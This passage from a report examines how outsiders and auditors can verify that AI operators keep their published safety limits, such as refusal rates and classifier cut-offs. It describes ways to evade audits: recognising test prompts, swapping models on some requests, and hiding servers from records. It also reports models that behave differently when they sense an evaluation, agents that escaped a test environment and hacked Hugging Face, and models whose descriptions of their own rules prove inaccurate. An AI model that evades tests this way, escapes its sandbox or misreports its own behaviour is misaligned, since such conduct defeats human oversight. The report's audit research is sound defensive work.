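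In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under section 5 of the FTC Act. A false statement about a safety filter could qualify if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, and can then seek large penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order.

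The White House accord that six technology leaders signed in September 2026 has no comparable penalty. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" on "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

| Instrument | Is breaking a self-set bound itself a violation? | Who would find out? |
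|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the bound is in the framework | Employees, or readers of published reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027, if it is in the framework | The new state office, or readers of published reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028, if it is in the framework | An independent auditor, yearly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not by itself | The AI Office |
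| FTC Act, section 5 | Only if the claim was deceptive | FTC investigators, usually after a complaint or news report |
| White House accord | No | The company's external auditor |

The breach condition implies that the state penalties alone could achieve little. In the next table, G is still $5 million and each penalty counts as the operator's entire loss.

| Loss if caught | L | Lowest p that deters the breach |
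|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one first violation in California, New York or Illinois | $1 million | None |
| The same penalty, plus surrender of the $5 million gain | $6 million | 83% |
| New York's original maximum for a first violation | $10 million | 50% |
| EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover | $300 million | 1.7% |

A $1 million penalty would not outweigh a $5 million gain even if detection were certain. Prosecutors might count several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach lasting 100 days is one violation or 100. Both states deliberately lowered their penalties. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and California reduced the SB 53 penalty from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. A finding that a company broke the law could still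 cost it far more than $1 million if it drove away customers or prompted other lawsuits.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own framework (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

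OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

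The Midas Project could make its accusation without inside access because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. To that extent, requiring companies to publish such documents raises p. But detecting a possible breach is not enough if the company can then dispute what it promised.

California sued OpenAI in November over a different event. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing for public nuisance and breach of its Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

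California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he succeeds, the court will have applied general consumer law to safety promises and imposed a remedy that SB 53 lacks. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

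Even a state with legal powers can struggle to find out what happened. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and his office says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June under several laws, including one on deceptive trade practices that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. It has also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without third-party oversight, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue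 AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would directly raise p.

Private groups are also relying on general law because they can't sue under SB 53. On 12 November, four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX through the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to halt further development. That request goes well beyond enforcing the companies' published limits.

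### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a company can be penalised for breaking limits it wrote itself, its lawyers have a reason to write limits that nobody can prove it broke. They could replace "the cut-off is at most 0.7", which is either true or false, with "our filters are appropriately strict", which is compatible with almost any setting. A breach would then be harder to prove, even if the penalty stayed the same.

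The evidence for this objection is thin. xAI added an escape clause to its numeric limits in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and removed the limits six months later. That timing is consistent with the objection, but xAI had also released a model that exceeded one of the limits, so it had reason to drop them even without a new law. Most other large developers already described their thresholds in words rather than numbers in 2025. OpenAI published the framework that the Midas Project's complaint concerns in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, so its ambiguity can't have been a response to the enacted law. The dispute does show that ambiguous wording can give a company a defence.

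Legislators can require developers to be precise, which helps, but a company can still describe its procedures at length without stating a limit that an outsider could test. New York's act requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", words that California's does not include, and the new state office could make rules defining that phrase. The EU's code calls for signatories to provide measurable risk tiers.

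The ban on misleading statements also partly covers vague language. An operator that called its filter "strict" while running it with t at 1.0 would have trouble defending the word. In less extreme cases the good-faith exemption favours the company, because a vague term usually has several reasonable readings. Audits may be a better way to deal with vague commitments. An Illinois auditor who can't tell whether a developer has complied with a commitment could write that in the report, and the developer would have to publish at least a summary. No one will know whether auditors will be that blunt about a paying client until after the duty begins in 2028.

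If the law only banned deceptive claims, a company's safest course would be to promise nothing. SB 53 rules that out by requiring large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they set thresholds and apply safeguards. Even a vague framework gives critics a text to quote, and the Midas Project based its case on one.

The objection is weaker still because SB 53 lets companies amend their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's requirements as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". If the 0.7 limit became too burdensome, our operator could lawfully raise t by amending its framework and explaining why. That makes publishing a precise limit less risky for the operator, but the public can't count on the limit lasting. A required notice period would keep most of that flexibility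 while giving people who rely on the limit time to respond.

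## Testing a refusal rate from outside

To check a behaviour bound, an outsider needs little more than an ordinary account. Take the limit xAI used to publish, that a system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A test of it has four steps:

1. Draw questions at random from a large secret collection.
2. Send each one in a new conversation, as an ordinary user would.
3. Grade each reply as refused or answered, using a rule written down before the test starts.
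4. Compute an upper confidence limit, which is the highest true answer rate that the results do not rule out.

### How many questions the 1-in-20 limit needs

Suppose an operator's system has a true answer rate of exactly 5%. It refuses any one question with probability 0.95 and all of n questions with probability 0.95^n, which is 4.8% for 59 questions. If a system refuses all 59, the tester can therefore report a rate "under 5%" with 95% confidence, meaning that a system at or above the limit would get this result less than 1 time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that the operator is compliant, which also depends on how likely compliance was before the test.

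The tester can allow a few answers by asking more questions. If the true rate is p, the probability of at most k answers to n questions is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this sum equal 0.05. With one answer allowed, 93 questions are enough to support "under 5%".

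Honest operators can easily fail these short tests. An operator whose true rate is 2%, well within its promise, passes the 59-question test only about 30% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true rate below 0.18%, which would probably require blocking many more harmless requests.

| Questions | Answers allowed | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
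|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 234 | 6 | 5.0% | 81% | 99% |
| 311 | 9 | 5.0% | 90% | Over 99% |

The 311-question test is a reasonable choice for an operator with a rate of about 2%. An operator at 3% would fail it almost half the time. An operator at 4% would need a test of roughly 3,700 questions to pass 90% of the time, so an operator that makes a numeric promise should leave a good margin between its actual rate and the promised one.

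### Stopping early and monitoring continuously

The calculation above assumes that the tester fixes the number of questions in advance and reports the result whatever it is. If an operator whose true rate is exactly 5% commissioned the 59-question test 14 times, it would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once, and could publish only that result. A tester who recomputes the limit after every question and stops when the limit looks good makes a similar mistake.

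Sequential tests are designed for checking results as they come in. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the tester chooses two answer rates to tell apart, here 2% and 5%, and keeps a running score. Each answer adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, and each refusal subtracts ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031. The operator fails if the score reaches 2.25 and passes if it falls to −2.89. These thresholds give about the same error rates as the 311-question test, but the test takes only about 200 questions on average if the operator's answer rate is 2%, and about 120 if it is 5%. An operator that refuses everything passes after 93 questions, and one that answers three of the first 15 fails at the third answer.

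Wald's test ends with a verdict, but a regulator may want to watch a system for years. The tester can instead keep a running score that starts at 1, doubles after each answer and is multiplied by 0.90/0.95, about 0.947, after each refusal. If the system's true answer rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that a compliant operator's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks. If the true rate is 10%, the score will typically reach 20 after roughly 150 questions.

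This score is slow to detect an operator that loosens its filter later. After 300 questions at a 2% answer rate, the score will usually be far below 0.001, and it would take a long run of answers to bring it back up. The tester can restart the score at 1 every month and raise the alarm threshold to 240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5%.

### Grading the replies

Even a small grading error can determine the result of a test of a 5% limit. If an automatic grader wrongly marked 3% of refusals as answers, a system that refused every question would pass the 59-question test only 17% of the time.

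A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real answers that the grader marks as answers, and f is the share of refusals that it marks as answers. The second kind of marking can make an operator seem to have broken its promise. If the grader marks 55 of 1,000 replies as answers, the observed rate is 5.5%, but with s at 95% and f at 3%, the corrected rate is 2.7% and more than half of the 55 were refusals. A grader can also hide a breach by missing real answers. If it misses half of them because they open with an apology, an observed rate of 4% means a true rate of 8%.

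The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. If the tester estimated f by reading 200 refusals and finding six that the grader got wrong, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.7%, before allowing for sampling error in the count of 55. It is usually better for people to read all 55 answers and a random sample of the remaining 945.

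People also have to agree on what counts as a refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) studied how accurately models predict their own refusals, and sorted replies into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Counting only full refusals, instead of full and partial ones, changed the measured accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, but by only 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B. The Claude and GPT models often declined part of a request and offered something else, while Llama tended to refuse or comply outright. An operator that promises a refusal rate without saying how it counts partial refusals therefore has a lot of latitude in what rate it reports.

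### Testing models against their own stated rules

If an operator has published no limit, a tester might ask the model what its rules are and check whether it follows them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) applied this method to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked each model when it refuses, when it complies and whether the framing of a request matters. Another model call classified each stated rule as absolute, conditional, adaptive (dependent on both conditions and framing) or too vague to test. Mittal then sent test prompts in fresh conversations and compared the replies with the rules, collecting 47,496 observations.

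| Model | Behaviour matching its stated rules | Refused original harmful prompts | Refused reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 56% | 19% |

Most mismatches came from models whose stated policy was to refuse a whole category without exception, but which then complied. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and complied with all ten of the original prompts in that category. The post is harmless, so the failure was the model's inaccurate description of itself. o4-mini's high score excludes 13 categories for which it gave no testable rule, in some cases because it refused to discuss its policy.

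The study probably overstates the inconsistency. Mittal acknowledges that pressing models for precise rules may have led them to claim more absolute policies than they would have volunteered. The grader looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted a long reply with none of them as compliance. Some of the reworded prompts were in Chinese, but Mittal's example phrases are all in English, so the grader may have missed refusals in other languages. The model that classified the rules was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications.

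All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may describe themselves more accurately. The results are still a good reason not to treat a chatbot's account of its own rules as evidence of a refusal floor, and an operator is bound only by the rules it has published itself.

### What a random sample cannot show

The drop after rewording, even if the grader exaggerated it, shows how narrowly a test result applies. A confidence limit applies only to the collection of questions the tester sampled from. If that collection contains only plain English requests, a pass is no evidence of how the model handles requests that are in Chinese, misspelled or spread over several messages.

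The questions also have to be independent. A tester who writes ten versions of each of 31 requests has 310 prompts, but a system that refuses one version will often refuse the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 310 prompts carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. A tester who treated this as the 311-question test would be running something close to the 59-question test.

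A low average failure rate also doesn't limit what an attacker can get. Suppose 1 in 100,000 possible wordings defeats the filter every time. A random test of 311 questions has a 0.3% chance of including one. But an attacker searches for a wording that works instead of picking at random, and can then reuse it for question after question. An even simpler method is to repeat the same question. If a system has an independent 2% chance of answering on each attempt, a user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

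Finding the worst prompt takes a search, such as a bug bounty or automated red-teaming. A search can prove that a weakness exists, but finding nothing gives no confidence limit, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A 1-in-20 promise is therefore best read as a statement about ordinary misuse.

### When the operator recognises the tester

All of this assumes that the system treats the tester like any other user, but an operator that can recognise test questions can easily cheat. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than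 users did.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly for fairness audits, which check whether an algorithm favours one group. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a guarantee called manipulation-proofness, which limits how much an operator can change the measured property after the audit without contradicting an answer it has already given. The guarantee holds if the property varies by less than a small margin across all the models that would have given the same answers to the auditor's questions.

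The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that the operator must give the same answer if the auditor repeats a question, and that the auditor must know what family of models the operator uses. Knowing the family helps little with a large language model, because an operator can block only the test questions, so the answers to 311 questions show very little about how the model would respond to others.

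*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single audit channel cannot detect a manipulation that satisfies the threshold, however many queries the auditor makes. This is because an operator that knows the questions and the threshold can choose any set of answers that passes. The auditor therefore needs some outside information about what the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) supplies this information as a set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect, so that answers that fit none of them are suspicious.

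An auditor can also plant check questions whose honest answers it already knows, for instance from an ordinary account. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a manipulation as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where the operator alters m of n answers, the auditor has k check questions and q is the probability that the operator can't tell a check question from the others. Suppose an operator with a true rate of 8% takes the 311-question test. It would answer about 25 questions, so it has to turn 16 answers into refusals to get down to nine. If q is 1, 20 check questions catch it 65% of the time and 50 catch it 93% of the time.

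For refusals, a tester can do better by choosing check questions that the system has already answered for an ordinary user. The operator must alter 16 of its 25 answers, so each of these questions has a 64% chance of being among them, and three questions give about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. Chatbots often give different replies to the same question, so one changed reply does not prove that the operator altered it. The tester should repeat each question several times from both the tester's account and the ordinary user's.

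Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the real questions in a larger set. The operator has to answer the whole set, and the auditor collects only the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. The operator must falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it with the check questions. But the operator still knows that the whole set is part of an audit. It could lower t from 0.8 to 0.6 for every question in the set, and only a comparison with ordinary accounts would reveal that.

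The model itself may recognise a test even if the operator did not intend it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Those models are now more than a year old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it refuses more when it suspects a test, the measured answer rate will be too low.

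To measure how much a model's answer rate changes when a question looks like a test, a tester can send similar questions in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like a real user's request. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between answer rates of 2% and 5% requires about 460 questions in each form. The comparison will miss the effect if both forms look artificial to the model.

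It is hard for a tester to look like a real user, because an account that sends 300 questions about weapons in an afternoon is conspicuous, and the operator may reasonably suspend it. The tester can spread the questions over many accounts and weeks and mix them with harmless requests. The tester may also want the operator to promise not to penalise its accounts, but handing over a list of them before the test would let the operator treat them differently. The tester can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the list before the test and reveal the list afterwards. The operator can then confirm which accounts belonged to the test without having known in advance.

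### Finding traffic that skips the filter

The same disguise matters for faults that affect only some requests. Suppose 1% of traffic skips the filter at random, and the chatbot answers every dangerous question that reaches it. The chance that none of n probes skips the filter is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 probes.

In practice the chatbot will refuse some questions by itself. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derived a formula for a closely related problem, in which a provider diverts part of its traffic to a cheaper model. The number of probes needed is at most

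ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where ε is the share of traffic diverted, q is the chance that a diverted request gives a telltale reply, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the problem. The chatbot in the Jev study failed to answer about 27% of harmful prompts without any filter, so q would be 0.73. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the tester needs 411 probes.

Both figures assume that a working filter never lets a dangerous question through. If it lets 0.4% through, a single answer doesn't prove that traffic is being diverted, and the tester has to show that the system answers more than 0.4% of the questions. That takes about 1,500 probes if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues show that when normal and diverted replies are hard to tell apart, the number of probes grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the share of traffic diverted, so halving that share quadruples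 the number of probes needed.

The probes also have to use the route where the safeguard is failing. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months on traffic from its contractor platforms, and a tester with an ordinary account could have sent a million probes in that time without using the affected route. Such a tester would also miss a failure on any route reserved for particular customers, unless they could pose as one of them.

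### Detecting a different model

A safety result for one model is weak evidence about another that the operator later serves under the same name. Statistical tests can sometimes detect such a switch from the replies alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from a commercial service with replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same word or word fragment. If replies from the same source match each other more closely than replies from different sources do, the models probably differ.

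With about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. More than half the time, it also detected light retraining on 1,000 examples, even when the test prompts were unrelated to the retraining. That is encouraging for safety, since an operator could weaken refusals by similar retraining. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per test, and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. A provider's software or settings can also change the replies, so a flag doesn't establish dishonesty.

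Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The provider can swap models on only some requests, recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the genuine model, or withhold technical data that makes comparison easier. When a quantised model handled 20% of requests, the detection rate of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when the quantised version handled every request. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, since a provider can tell it to give a different one.

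Later methods mainly address partial swapping. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks just one reply per prompt from the service against many replies from a local copy of the model. The tester can therefore use varied, natural prompts instead of conspicuously repeating the same ones. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to questions at the edge of their knowledge, and covers 16 commercial services from eight model families.

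Zhang and colleagues test a service by requesting short random strings, because each model's attempts at randomness have their own biases. Using replies from 17 models, they simulated a provider that diverted 30% of requests to another model. With 80 requests, they detected the diversion 85% of the time on average across the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to qualify, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The excluded pairs were mostly close relatives. The method also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, because of real differences in precision and software. Many of those differences would be false alarms for someone checking a safety promise.

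In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to ignore such harmless differences. They score how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the advertised model. A provider's ordinary settings tend to shift all the scores together, so they adjust for a common shift, then count the replies that still look out of place. On 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. The older tests, adapted to tolerate the same harmless differences, detected none of the 10% swaps in the comparison.

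The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform. When the provider used it for longer replies, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a 25% swap. A provider could plausibly make this substitution in practice. Zhang and colleagues also cite other research on an evasion in which a provider trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

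Mei and colleagues' method requires the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for systems such as Claude or GPT. For these systems, Gao and colleagues suggest that a tester can collect replies on the day of a safety test and later check whether new replies come from the same distribution. A difference would show that something had changed, but the change might be an improvement.

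Such a test could also miss a change to the safety classifier in the running example, because the classifier writes no text. A tester would need to keep a secret set of questions that score close to the cut-off, and resend them at intervals, to notice that the operator had replaced the classifier or raised t. If the system blocked 90 of 100 such questions in January and 50 in June, the safeguards had probably loosened, but the tester couldn't tell whether t had risen above 0.7, the classifier had changed or the chatbot itself had started refusing less.

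## Audits with access to the operator's systems

If a system blocks 90 of 100 test questions in January and only 50 in June, an auditor inside the company can look up what changed. The main pieces of evidence each answer a different question about the running example:

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| The live cut-off, read from the servers that handle requests | Is t at most 0.7 now? |
| The change history | Was t at most 0.7 on every earlier date? |
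| Routing rules | Does every request go through the classifier? |
| Exemption lists | Which customers skip the classifier? |
| Sampled logs | Did the system block the requests that scored 0.7 or more? |
| The classifier's weights | Is this the promised classifier, and how well does it work? |

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes several ways this can happen. After the audit, an operator might relax a filter's threshold, swap in another classifier, or change the routing for some users or at certain times of day. An auditor might also examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that the company offers elsewhere.

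An auditor who read the routing rules would have found the flag that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on contractor traffic, but one who sampled logs would have missed it because the flag also stopped the logging. An auditor working only from records would have had to compare the number of requests the models answered with the number the classifiers scored to notice the gap.

### The running example under audit

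Suppose an auditor checks the operator's promise for the first half of the year. The two sides first write down the exact claim: from 1 January to 30 June, the classifier with the published hash screened every request to the public chatbot, except those from exempt customers, and t never exceeded 0.7. Before the auditor sees any evidence, they also agree who can redact the report and on what grounds.

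The auditor then asks for the full change history, a map of every route a request can take, the exemption list, the logs of scores and decisions, and monthly request totals from the billing department. The auditor, not the operator, chooses which servers to check for the live value of t, and it is 0.62 on all of them.

According to the change history, however, an engineer raised t to 0.74 for six hours on 14 March to stop a flood of false refusals. An auditor who only checked the live setting once a week, at a random time, would have had less than a 4% chance of catching the change.

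The logs provide a separate check. If t stayed at or below 0.7, no request from an ordinary user that scored 0.7 or more should have got through. The auditor finds 212 such requests, all from those six hours on 14 March. In case the operator falsified the logged scores, the auditor also rescores 3,000 randomly chosen requests with the classifier whose hash the operator published in January. If 1 in 1,000 logged scores were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

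The operator reads a draft, corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. The auditor then publishes an opinion. Financial auditors have standard forms for this: they can accept a claim, accept it with stated exceptions, reject it, or decline to give an opinion because they lack evidence. Here the auditor accepts the claim with an exception:

"In our opinion, the operator kept its cut-off at or below 0.7 on its public chatbot from 1 January to 30 June, except for six hours on 14 March. We read the settings and logs ourselves. We did not examine the versions sold to the 41 exempt customers."

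The public now knows that the operator kept its promise almost all the time, the times it failed to, and what the auditor left out. It still doesn't know that t is 0.62. But readers have to trust the auditor's honesty and competence, and they learn nothing from the opinion about how well the classifier works.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing practice. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on this non-public evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. In these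 reviews, METR judges whether an argument is sound, which is harder and leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a number stayed below 0.7.

### Levels of access and assurance

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the model's weights and internal calculations to mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to see what it can do. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system, such as code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

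Outside-the-box access is the most useful of the three for a setting bound, because the value of t is in the operator's configuration, not in the classifier's weights. White-box access matters more for a behaviour bound, since an auditor who can calculate how each change of wording affects the score will find weaknesses that random questions miss.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column applies each level to the running example.

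| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of the system and some internal information, usually for a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | The operator states that t is at most 0.7, and nothing in the tests contradicts it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Internal records, staff interviews and the ability to remove safeguards, for months | $1 million or more | t was at most 0.7 in the records and systems the auditor sampled |
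| AAL-3, high | Authority to examine anything, with continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | t has stayed at or below 0.7, barring very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks with hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | t has stayed at or below 0.7 even if the operator tried to cheat |

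The audit described above is roughly an AAL-2 audit of a single claim. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor at that level to catch negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud. An operator could deceive the auditor by running a second set of servers with t at 0.9 and keeping them out of every record.

They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the estimates are for much broader assessments, so checking one setting should cost less. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would probably get more of it if companies followed the recommendations. Readers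 therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but less so about their lists of what each level would miss.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, CAISI could take control in about half its attempts. Anthropic also lists CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute among its outside testers. These tests find weaknesses in a product but don't establish whether a company is keeping a published limit.

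Embedded evaluators could do that, because they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner that month. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

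The terms of access vary widely. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the terms for Anthropic's evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out much of what is known about the terms for those two organisations.

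| Evaluator | Work | Limits on access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and office space | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
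| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert their developers' controls | Selected models and data, with OpenAI choosing which staff are pre-approved for interviews | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, planned from early December | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

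Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

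For public safety bounds, what the assessors examine matters more than whether they have access to Slack. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This work could be valuable, but an assessor could do it perfectly without learning how OpenAI sets its filters.

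METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what checking a safety bound requires, since METR can publish findings about the company's practices. But METR's staff don't have access to customer data, so they can't read a random sample of conversations. A privacy-preserving tool could partly substitute for reading them. Three research groups, including METR, have used such a tool to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and Anthropic limited its right to review their work to matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. To check a cut-off, the tool would only need to report the highest score among the requests that got through, without revealing any text.

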